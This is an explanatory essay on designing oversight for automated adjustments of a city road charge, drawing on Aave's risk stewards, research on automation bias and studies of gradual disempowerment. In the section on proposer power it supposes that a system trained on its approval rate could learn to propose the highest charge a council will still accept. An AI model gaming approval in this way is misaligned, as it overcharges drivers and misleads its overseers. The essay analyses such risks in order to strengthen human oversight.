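Aave can copy its blockchain and simulate how an update would affect every loan. The city can work out every driver's new bill, but it can't simulate in the same way who will take the bus or miss an appointment. The city does have much more time to correct mistakes. A four-hour delay was far too long at Aave but would hardly matter for a charge that changes once a quarter. But the city could miss a small error for months, because no traders are waiting to exploit it.

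Compensation was also simpler at Aave. The losses were financial, public records showed which accounts had lost money, and token holders could vote to pay from the treasury. A public body will usually need legal authority and a budget for refunds, so the council should arrange both before launch. Aave's borrowers had also chosen to use the service, and those who lost money had borrowed close to the limit. Many drivers have no practical alternative to paying the charge, so the city has reason to test more carefully than a private service might.

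The failed update used a simple calculation, not a learned model. The calculation produced the right target, and the error came from how the software and the contract applied it. The road-charge city could therefore have the same kind of failure with its fixed formula. If it used a learned model, it would also have to test the model's predictions, then test them again after each retraining.

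## Making human approval a real decision

Tests and limits restrain the changes a system makes alone. For a major change, the main safeguard is human approval, which works only if the approver would notice a bad proposal and could stop it.

Suppose the road-charge system recommends raising the charge from $4.00 to $4.50, which is more than its step limit allows. Somebody with an hour, the speed data and a colleague who understands the traffic model can work out whether the city needs the rise. Somebody with five minutes and the system's own summary can check little more than the arithmetic. An approver needs:

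- enough time to examine the proposal;
- enough knowledge to judge what the change would do, and to whom;
- at least one alternative to compare it with;
- the authority to refuse it;
- no penalty for refusing, such as extra paperwork or a worse performance rating.

People who have all of this may still accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called *automation bias*. It can lead them to follow bad advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag.

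### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful". Together, they suggested that overseers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information instead of depending on the algorithm.

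Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green concludes that human oversight gives governments false confidence in flawed systems, and that an agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it adopts the algorithm.

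Most of this evidence concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant. Someone approving a road charge decides on a rule for 60,000 drivers and usually has more time. Green also points out that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This is a serious problem when the approver has to judge a traffic forecast, but it matters less for questions of value, such as whether disabled drivers should pay.

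In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, did not find that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. But in the second, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

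The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect the scandal made officials more alert. The comparison with a human expert also limits what the results show, since people could trust both too much.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored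 gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same limited extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the discriminatory AI biased their choices against women and Italians. Reviewers can evidently ignore much of a system's useful advice and still absorb its bias, so frequent refusals don't show that oversight is working.

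Trials with newer AI systems come mostly from medicine, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnoses whether doctors saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

Bad advice does more damage. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients and found that a deliberately biased AI cut their diagnostic accuracy from 73% to about 62%. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent this drop. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those given only correct advice from a language model scored 84.9%, while those given errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%.

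*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted an error made by the AI in only 0.2%. But those percentages include cases in which the AI was right. The pathologists adopted one in ten of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 2% of observations, but half of them if it was wrong in 0.4%. To judge how good its approvers are, a city needs to know the share of faulty proposals they accept, which it can't work out from a low overall error rate.

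The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computed risk score. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They could also read the allegations and the family's records, so they had ways to tell that a score looked wrong.

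That probably explains much of the difference between the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) re-examined earlier experiments in which people had supervised AI successfully, and concluded that they had probably had information the AI lacked. This advantage shrinks as models improve. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is much easier than solving the problem. The road-charge city should therefore give approvers information that the system lacks, such as complaints, planned roadworks and manual traffic counts.

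### Why adding a person may not cure the fault

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that algorithms are bad at something people do well, such as noticing unusual circumstances, and so requires a person in the process. But a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone. The person may get bored, lose the skill through lack of practice, or see the case too late to change anything.

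A human approver would probably not have prevented Aave's failure in March 2026, because the reference rate that the agent proposed was correct. The error was in the price cap that the contract calculated afterwards, and ordinary code can check that cap more reliably than a person can.

Crootof and colleagues list several jobs a person in the loop might do, including correcting errors, keeping the service going when the machine fails, giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it, and slowing the process down. These jobs can conflict. An officer whose job is to slow hasty changes will look bad if the city also judges her by how quickly she clears proposals.

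They recommend that lawmakers decide what the person is there to do and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the technology, staffing and training. They take no general position on whether a person or an algorithm should decide. In the road-charge city, software can check the sums and the limits. The approver's main job is to judge who gains and loses from a major change, and whether the council wants that. If a sensor is faulty, the city should replace it, because an officer who sees only the average speed can't correct for the fault.

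### When review becomes the bottleneck

Some officials think human review itself is the problem. Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, said in 2026 that the most ambitious uses of AI left no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that one of his units carries out about 500,000 truck and bus safety inspections a year, in an industry with some 7 million drivers, and believes it misses many fraudulent carriers. AI agents could request documents from carriers and do other low-risk work. But in the same publication, officials from the Department of Energy and the agency that runs Medicare said people would always stay involved.

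Saini is right about the arithmetic. Imagine a transport department with hundreds of parking prices, loading hours and bus timetables. Its three reviewers can each spend 120 hours a month on proposals, or 360 hours in total. If its AI system produces 400 proposals a month, each proposal gets 54 minutes of review. If a language-model agent raises the number to 4,000, each gets 5.4 minutes, and the department would need 30 reviewers to restore the 54 minutes.

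If the department divided the time unevenly and gave the 300 most important proposals an hour each, only 60 hours would remain for the other 3,700. That is less than a minute apiece, too little for anyone to make a real decision about a bus timetable. The department would do better to classify the harmless changes as minor, put them under a mandate with limits and tests, and admit that nobody approves them one by one. It could also cap major proposals at 400 a month, so that the reviewers' time determines how many the system may submit.

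Saini's argument therefore supports automating minor changes much more than removing people from major ones. He spoke of offloading "benign decisions", and his example applies existing rules to particular carriers, as billing software does to drivers.

People who use AI agents already face this overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Some accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request told users too little, for example by showing a short command that ran a hidden script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works well.

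*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners' supervision of agents varied with fatigue, time pressure, trust and how risky the task seemed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it impossible for a person to approve each action of an agent that plans and carries out a long task. It recommends reserving individual approval for cases that are above a certain value or affect vulnerable people. If the city's agent drafts an exemption for delivery vans, the council should decide on the finished text and its effects, but it doesn't need to approve each traffic report the agent opens.

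### The power of whoever writes the proposal

Even diligent approvers can get a poor result if all they can do is accept or refuse. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in 1978 with a model of votes on public spending. In their model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a refusal leaves everything as it is.

Suppose the road charge is $4.00 and the council's ideal charge is $5.00. The council dislikes a charge that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If it refuses a proposal, the charge stays $1.00 away from its ideal, so it will accept any charge closer than that, meaning anything between $4.00 and $6.00.

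Now suppose the system's objective function gives its best score to a charge of $8.00, perhaps because a programmer included revenue in it. A proposal of $8.00 would fail. The highest whole-cent charge that the council prefers to $4.00 is $5.99, so the system can do best by proposing that. The council approves it and is, by its own measure, one cent better off than before. Drivers pay 99 cents a day more than the council would have chosen, or almost $15 million a year between them. (The $6.00 ceiling in the mandate limits only what the system may do alone, so it wouldn't stop the council from approving more.)

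In general, if the current charge is *q* and the council wants a higher charge *c*, the proposer can win approval for almost 2*c* − *q*. With the council still wanting $5.00, the results are:

| Current charge | Proposer can win almost |
|---|---|
| $3.00 | $7.00 |
| $4.00 | $6.00 |
| $4.80 | $5.20 |

The further the current charge is from what the council wants, the more a proposal can overshoot and still be approved, because the council may prefer it to keeping an outdated charge. Romer and Rosenthal later found a similar pattern in Oregon's school budgets, where districts tended to spend more if a refusal would have left their schools with very little. Regular small corrections can therefore protect the council if they keep the charge close to what it wants.

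This can happen even if the system doesn't understand politics. If engineers train a model to get its proposals approved while scoring well on revenue, it may learn from past votes roughly how high it can go and still get approved. The city should therefore never use the approval rate as a training goal.

The model also assumes that the council knows which charge it wants. In practice, the council's view depends on forecasts, which the system may also supply. If an overstated congestion forecast leads the council to believe that $5.50 is the right charge, the council will accept anything below $7.00. A 50-cent error in the council's judgement therefore adds a dollar to the charge the proposer can get approved.

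### Designing the approval step

The council can remove the proposer's advantage by keeping the power to amend. If it can change $5.99 to $5.00, it has no reason to settle for the higher charge. It still needs to know the effects of a $5.00 charge, so the proposal has to describe the effects of more than one amount.

Offering several options helps only if the system doesn't choose them all. Otherwise, it could offer only $5.99, $6.50 and $7.00. The mandate should specify at least two options, such as keeping the current charge and setting the lowest charge likely to meet the speed target. Each option should state its effects in terms people recognise. "A daily commuter pays $125 more a year" is more useful than "base charge +$0.50".

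The experiments in *Confirmation bias* suggest that opposing arguments can help modestly. Participants judged answers from an AI they knew was usually right. Seeing arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but no method tested had an overall advantage. The city could have a staff member write the best case against each major proposal.

Approvers can also make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI system's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite experiments in which people who decided first relied less on a machine's advice or worked better with the machine. The responsible officer could look at the traffic data, write down a charge, and only then open the proposal. If the two charges differ by a dollar, she can investigate why. This takes time, so it suits a few major proposals much better than 4,000 small ones.

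Independent analysis is the best protection against a misleading forecast. In the earlier example, a separate estimate of congestion could bring the council back from $5.50 to $5.00, and so reduce the most it would accept from almost $7.00 to almost $6.00. The analyst should start from the raw data rather than the system's conclusion. In the second *Confirmation bias* study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The city can't afford a full study of every proposal, but it should pay for one before it changes who pays or where the charge applies.

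The value of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two reviewers work. If each misses 30% of faulty proposals for unrelated reasons, only 9% will get past both. If they read the same misleading summary, they may both miss the same 30%. At Aave, LlamaRisk's review did not catch the flaw in the price-cap agent's limits either. Adding a second reviewer also halves the time available for each review, from 54 minutes to 27 in the department with 400 proposals. The two should record their decisions separately, and the department should reserve double review for the changes that would be hardest to reverse.

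The second reviewer could be another AI system, which would save time but make different mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments in which language models checked compliance work. Some models confidently rejected correct work, but elaborate records of how the work was done did not make the models miss more errors. A city that uses an AI reviewer should therefore test it on good proposals as well as bad ones, and let a person see what it has rejected.

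The city can test human reviewers in the same way by planting faulty proposals among the real ones. Airports similarly use software that adds images of weapons to luggage scans to test screeners. The permissions experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also mixed 7 actions that went too far with 11 that the task required, so the researchers knew which ones participants should stop.

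The department with 400 proposals a month could plant 20 faulty ones, which would take 18 reviewer hours. After five months it would have 100 results. If reviewers had caught 80 of the faults, their true detection rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. With only ten planted faults and eight caught, the range would be 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be useful. A council that votes on four major changes a year can't learn much this way, so the test is for the staff who advise it. They should know that tests take place, and software must prevent a planted proposal from taking effect.

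The public would learn more from the detection rate for planted faults than from the refusal rate. A 2% refusal rate could mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the system is good. A reviewer who has to meet a refusal target can reach it by rejecting harmless proposals, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study often overruled the AI but did not make better choices. Refusal rates are still worth publishing, broken down by type of change, because a sudden fall after the workload doubles would be a reason to investigate. The city should publish the detection rate next to them.

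Refusing should also be no harder than approving. Green describes policies that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. Allegheny's staff overrode wrong scores anyway, but tired reviewers with a long queue may not. The city could require reviewers to explain either decision in two sentences, and leave refusals out of performance ratings. Formal authority may not be enough, since the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The city could give reviewers both by sending them the measured traffic speeds six months after each decision.

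Finally, the mandate has to specify what happens if nobody acts. Under the telephone fund's rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a figure that the agency had already reviewed took effect if nobody acted. A proposal for a major change that nobody has reviewed should instead lapse, say after 60 days, leaving the old charge in place. Otherwise, the most changes would be approved in the busiest months, when reviewers have the least time.

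If a proposal lapses because the council doesn't vote, an outdated charge stays in place, which strengthens the case for the next proposal. A chairman can also block a proposal by leaving it off the agenda. The city can limit both problems by publishing a list of lapsed proposals and requiring a vote on any that the system submits a second time. In an emergency, such as a bridge closure that sends traffic through the centre, the mandate could let a named official approve a temporary charge. The charge would end after 30 days unless the council voted to keep it.

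## Keeping small changes from adding up to a large one

Over several years, the road-charge system can make small changes that each stay within its limits but add up to a policy that nobody decided on or would have chosen. This is called *drift*. Careful approval of major changes doesn't prevent it, because the small changes that cause it don't go to the council for approval.

### What can drift

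Five parts of the scheme can drift, and the step limit restrains only the charge itself:

- the setting, if the charge rises by 5% quarter after quarter;
- the meaning of the target, if "20 to 30 km/h" comes to refer to different roads, hours or sensors;
- the model, if each retraining or vendor update makes it charge slightly more for the same traffic;
- the limits, if the council relaxes them a little each time they get in the way;
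- the staff's ability to judge, if they no longer work out charges themselves.

Officials can also use a target for a new purpose without changing its wording or its sensors. *Three Routes to Pension Reform* (2010) uses the term *conversion* for putting old settings to new uses. San Francisco's board came close to this when it raised every meter price during a budget deficit, though it did vote on the change. If a vendor gave revenue slightly more weight in each release of a learned model, the road charge could become a tax without a vote.

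Small updates can add up to a large change without the city noticing if it compares each version of the model only with the one before. Suppose the vendor can release an update without approval if the update's charges stay within 3% of the previous version's for the same traffic. Five yearly updates that each raise charges by 2% would all pass, but together they would raise charges by 10.4%. The city should keep a copy of the version the council approved, run it on the same data as each new update, and apply the 3% limit to the difference between the two. This requires the vendor to keep an old model working, and a series of real improvements will eventually need a council vote.

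The loss of judgement is harder to measure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, argues that each decision that bypasses people weakens an institution's ability to judge, until officials keep their formal authority but can no longer contest the machines' decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related point about a single user. A check at launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm also depends on how often the user second-guesses the system, which changes with use. The city should therefore repeat its tests of reviewers every year. If they caught 80 of 100 planted faults in the first year and 60 in the third, their approvals have become less reliable, even if the procedure is the same.

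### When the rule stays still

In political science, *policy drift* has an older and nearly opposite meaning. Most American social programmes had resisted cuts since the 1970s, but Jacob Hacker (2004) argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that they protected people less and less completely because they did not keep up with changes in society. In *Layering and Drift*, a blog post on a later chapter by Hacker, Farrell (2005) points to the many places in the American system where somebody can veto a change. These make it very hard to abolish a programme openly, but they also make it easy to block an update, which may be all a programme's opponents need to do.

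If the council froze the road charge at $4.00 and prices in general rose by 3% a year, the charge would be worth $2.98 in today's money after ten years, even though nobody had voted to lower it. A safeguard that stops the system from adjusting can therefore produce the kind of drift Hacker describes, and the council has to weigh that risk against the risk of small adjustments adding up to a large change.

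### How far permitted steps can go

If traffic stays slow and the charge rises by the full 5% every quarter, it will rise 20 times in five years. Without the $6.00 ceiling, the charge would go from $4.00 to $10.61 (4 × 1.05²⁰), and a daily driver would pay about $1,650 a year more. The ceiling reduces that extra cost to $500 a year, but the last charge anybody approved would still be $4.00.

The charge can also drift without consistent pressure in either direction. Suppose sensor errors alone make it equally likely to rise or fall by 5% each quarter. Its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of quarters, so after 20 quarters it is 5% × √20, or about 22%. The chance that the charge ends at least 20% above or below $4.00 is about 38%.

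The real charge would wander less because the no-change band keeps it the same in many quarters. It would also wander less if drivers respond to the price, because a charge that has wandered too high will speed up traffic, and the formula will then lower the charge. But the San Francisco data showed no visible response to single price changes, so the city shouldn't count on this correction if its steps are small.

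Aave's stewards may move the point at which traders can liquidate a loan by up to 0.5 percentage points every 72 hours. They could make 121 such changes in a year, or about 60 points in total, which is enough to lower that point from 80% of the collateral's value to 20%. The stewards can also make a large change deliberately, in steps. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026), a notice of changes to collateral settings, explains that when its method produces a change bigger than the limit, it applies the largest one permitted. The rest can follow after the 72-hour wait. The total change therefore needs a separate limit.

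### How Aave's limits loosened

The limits on Aave's stewards described earlier date from 2024. In March 2025 token holders voted on ACI's *[ARFC] Risk Steward Parameter Updates Phase 3* (2025), a proposal from another firm working for Aave. ACI argued that the stewards had operated successfully for several months and that full votes on routine changes took up too much of the technical firms' time. The proposal raised the step for the liquidation point from 0.25 to 0.5 points and the step for extra interest from 5 to 20 points. ACI had reduced the collateral steps to 0.5 points before the vote. Holders of about 783,000 tokens voted in favour, and holders of fewer than three tokens voted against.

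In June 2026 LlamaRisk, by then one of the two stewards, proposed cutting the cooldown from 72 hours to 36 for the caps on deposits and borrowing and for four settings that determine interest rates, in *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment*. To limit Aave's exposure, LlamaRisk had recently tightened the caps until they were close to the amounts already deposited or borrowed. When demand jumped, the stewards could raise a cap once but then had to wait three days to raise it again, which made the tight caps "a blocker on healthy growth". The collateral settings kept their 72-hour cooldown because changing them affects existing loans more.

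The one reply on Aave's forum supported the change, partly because it would not expand "the existing risk boundaries". The limits on each step stayed the same, but a cap that could previously double every three days could now quadruple in that time. Over twelve days, it could grow 256-fold instead of 16-fold. Most actual increases are much smaller. Of five that LlamaRisk recommended on 25 June, four were between 10% and about 33%, and one was the full 100%.

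The effect of the two proposals together is easiest to see in the setting for extra interest:

| Rules | Step limit | Cooldown | Most it can move per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 points | 72 hours | 1.7 points |
| March 2025 vote | 20 points | 72 hours | 6.7 points |
| June 2026 proposal | 20 points | 36 hours | 13.3 points |

Both proposals had sensible reasons, and together they raised the maximum speed eightfold in under two years. Neither stated how far a setting could move in a month or a year.

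The limits on automated changes loosened too, though in this case each step became smaller. A pilot described in Aave DAO's *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* (2024) covered one token on one market and allowed the extra-interest setting to move by up to 5 points a day. The later agent could move it by up to 4 points every eight hours, or 12 points a day.

The cooldown proposal reached a binding vote in August. Such a vote begins with a security review and stays open for at least three days, according to Aave DAO's *Aave Governance Process Document v1*. Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) lists the proposal among those its team reviewed that month and reports that Aave Labs and LlamaRisk applied a change to the stewards' configuration, probably the cooldown change.

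Aave got one important thing right by requiring the stewards to ask the token holders for looser limits. But people can also relax the voting rules. Consensys' *DeFi Protocol Governance Report July 2022 Week 3* (2022) described a July 2022 proposal, then still open for voting, to cut the quorum for Aave's most critical decisions from 20% to 7%. In the road-charge city, anyone asking to relax a limit should have to state the furthest the setting could then move in a year, next to the same figure for the original mandate.

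### A limit on the total

A *cumulative limit* caps how far a setting may move from the last value that people approved. Suppose the council sets the limit at 15% and the approved charge is $4.00. The system may then set any charge from $3.40 to $4.60. Two rises of 5% bring the charge to $4.20 and then $4.41. A third would bring it to $4.63, which is outside the range, so the council has to decide. The system can make three 5% cuts, to $3.43, before it has to ask. The limit also catches a major change that somebody has split into small ones.

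If the council approves every request, the range moves up each time and 20 rises still bring the charge to $10.61, but only after six council votes and a decision to lift the ceiling. The cumulative limit therefore doesn't rule out an extreme charge, but it ensures that people have to approve one.

The main drawback is that the system stops when conditions are changing fastest. If a large employer moves into the centre and traffic stays slow for a year, the system will have to stop for a vote by the third quarter. False alarms should be rarer. If the charge moved up or down at random by 5% every quarter, it would reach the limit after about 12 changes on average, or three years. Inflation is more of a nuisance, because a charge that only kept up with 3% annual inflation would use up the 15% in less than five years. The council can avoid this by defining the limit in inflation-adjusted dollars.

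Changes that stay within the limit for each setting can still add up to a large change for one group. If the charge rose by 15% to $4.60 and the residents' $1.00 discount fell by 15% to 85 cents, residents would pay $3.75 instead of $3.00, or 25% more. The cumulative limit should apply to each group's final bill as well as to each setting.

Small changes can also add up across mandates. If a household spends $3,000 a year on the road charge, parking, bus fares and rubbish collection, and different systems each raise one of these charges by 15%, the household pays $450 more a year without any council vote. A public list of every mandate, with the total change since the last approval, would let the council consider them together.

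### Going back to the approved value

The mandate can also include a reset. In the simplest version, the charge returns to $4.00 every two years unless the council confirms the current amount. But if the charge had risen to $4.41 because the streets were full, the reset would cut it by 9% overnight, nearly twice the step limit, and would probably fill the streets again.

A gentler version moves the charge a tenth of the way back towards $4.00 each quarter before the system makes its adjustment. With random steps of 5%, the typical distance from $4.00 would then settle at about 11%, compared with 22% after 20 quarters without the pull. But the pull also acts on justified changes. If the streets need a charge of $4.60, it would work against the formula every quarter, and drivers would see more small changes. This version suits settings where measurements are noisy but the right value rarely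 changes.

### Letting the mandate expire

An expiry date addresses drift that no limit on the charge can catch, because the council can also review the target, the model and the staff when it decides whether to renew the mandate. It also changes who has to get past Farrell's veto points. Supporters of a mandate that lapses after three years must win a vote to renew it, whereas a permanent mandate stays in force until a council faction that dislikes it wins a vote to repeal it.

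Renewal can become routine, though. The ENS DAO, whose members govern a naming service for blockchain addresses, gave a security council the power to veto decisions until 24 July 2026. As the date approached, members voted on renewing the council for two more years. The proposal replaced a council member who was no longer active, so the expiry date did prompt a useful check. But it also added a function that would allow the next renewal with a single vote, without deploying a new contract and granting the council its role again, as had been required until then.

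Making renewal easy is reasonable if the old procedure was mostly technical work, but it reduces the pressure to review. The road-charge mandate could require an independent report before any renewal vote. It should also specify what happens if the council forgets to vote. The most cautious option is to keep the charge at its current level and stop the adjustments. The charge would then slowly go out of date, as Hacker described, but drivers wouldn't face a sudden jump.

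### Comparison areas and tests for direction

If a scheme has many prices, the public body can leave some of them unadjusted, as San Francisco did in its pilot's two control areas. Keeping such areas for longer would let the body see whether years of adjustments had made streets better than leaving the price alone. But people there would face an outdated price, and drivers may move between areas, which makes the comparison less reliable. The road-charge city has only one charge, and if it kept one entrance at $4.00, drivers would crowd into it. The city would learn more by running the originally approved rule on current data and publishing what that rule would have charged.

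Another test is to count rises and falls. If they are equally likely, the chance of at least 12 rises in 14 changes is about 0.6%, so that many rises suggests that something is pushing the setting upward. The test is less useful for a single quarterly charge, because 14 changes take at least three and a half years and a 15% cumulative limit would have stopped the climb long before. It is more useful for settings that change every week. Testing many settings also produces false alarms. Among 1,000 parking blocks, about six would show that many rises by chance.

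LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* for June 2026 lists 15 notices of changes by Aave's stewards, eight with "increases" in the title and two with "reductions". The July edition lists 20, with 13 increases and three reductions. Across both months, the notices whose titles give a direction include 21 increases and five reductions. If increases and reductions were equally likely, 21 or more increases out of 26 would occur about once in 800 times.

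The stewards may still have done nothing wrong. They had recently cut the caps close to actual use, so any growth in demand would lead to increases, and the notices cover many different markets. In the road-charge city, slow traffic would also tend to persist from one quarter to the next and produce runs of rises. A failed direction test should therefore prompt the operator to explain the run in public, but it's a poor reason to stop the system automatically.

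### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, through steps that each look reasonable. The argument has six premises:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but not automatically.
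2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread. Companies can use economic power to change regulation, for example.
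6. If several systems fail people together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which could threaten even their survival.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff public offices, and officials can question or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs its citizens for these things with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. In their milder scenario, elections and oversight boards remain, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Reviewing those systems may require more AI.

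Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the changes may not be enough to stop them, because pressure in one area weakens resistance in another. Firms that profit from replacing workers, for example, can also spend money on changing public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues don't think checks and balances would be enough either. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it protects them from the economy but makes them more dependent on the state just as it needs them less.

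Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in this account only makes things worse, when people also organise against changes they dislike. He thinks gradual scenarios leave out conflict and collective action, and that a smooth slide without serious opposition is therefore unlikely. His objection fits a road charge well, because 60,000 drivers see the price every day and can vote. It fits a hidden setting, such as the tolerance for model updates, less well, because few people would know there was anything to oppose. Aave's history contains both kinds of feedback. The stewards tightened the caps to limit exposure, and the tighter caps then became the reason for a shorter cooldown.

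Another question is what counts as control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, holds that deferring to a system is not in itself a problem.

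By that standard, a single bounded mandate falls far short of disempowerment. The council can repeal it, drivers still elect the council, and the city depends on their taxes as much as before. Automating a quarterly calculation removes very little human labour, and the premises about taxation and the army barely apply to it. Kulveit and colleagues present the larger argument as a possible course of events, supported by historical comparisons, so a city can't use it to estimate how likely the outcome is.

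The part about officials does carry over. A clerk who calculated the charge by hand might have asked why it had gone up six times in a row, but the software won't flag the increases unless somebody has programmed a test for them. A council's formal power to repeal the mandate is of little use if nobody on the staff can run the scheme without the vendor. A single mandate can cause that problem in one department, and forty from the same vendor could cause it across a whole city, even if each was sensible when the council adopted it.

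Measuring this kind of loss is still mostly a research problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists priorities from Kulveit and colleagues' work, including telling helpful assistance from displacement and finding the point beyond which human influence is badly compromised. It suggests that methods for tracking data over time might reveal a slow loss of control before the worst effects occur. A city could start by tracking three numbers each year: the share of changes that took effect without approval, the share of planted faults that reviewers caught, and the time staff needed to calculate a charge without the system. None of them has a known danger level, but the council could see whether they are rising or falling before it votes on renewal.

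## Deciding who answers for an adjustment and how it can be challenged

When the system raises the road charge from $4.00 to $4.20, no person has decided on that particular rise. A driver who thinks it is wrong still needs to be able to complain to someone who can find out what happened and correct any mistake.

*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences. This follows the definition by Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), who calls the person or organisation that has to explain the *actor* and the body that judges the *forum*. He lists seven elements, which the city could apply to the rise like this:

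| Element | The rise to $4.20 |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The head of the transport department reports to the council's transport committee |
| An obligation | The mandate requires a report on every change |
| Explanation and justification | The head explains why the formula produced $4.20 and why the city should keep using it |
| Conduct | The head ran the system, maintained the sensors and left the system switched on |
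| Questions | The committee can summon the head and see the data |
| Judgement | The committee decides whether the rise was justified |
| Consequences | The committee can order refunds, suspend the system or reprimand the head |

The software can't answer for the adjustment, because it has no duties and nothing to lose. The head didn't choose the $4.20 figure, so she answers for her own conduct, such as ignoring a warning about a faulty sensor.

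Publishing every change, as San Francisco does with its meter prices, is not enough by this definition. Bovens treats openness as only a precondition for accountability, because published data may help a forum but nobody has to examine them. Public consultation doesn't qualify either, because it happens before the decision. It must be possible for the actor to face consequences, although the forum doesn't have to punish anyone.

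A public body usually faces several forums that apply different standards. A court may find the rise lawful while an auditor finds that the city paid too much for its sensors. A drivers' association can embarrass the department but can't order a refund. The mandate should therefore specify who can order refunds and who can stop the system.

### How responsibility gets lost

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, which arises when so many people contribute to a result that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. In the road-charge city, one council chose the target speeds, a consultant wrote the formula, a vendor programmed it and a technician installed the sensors. Some of them will have left by the time anyone discovers a mistake.

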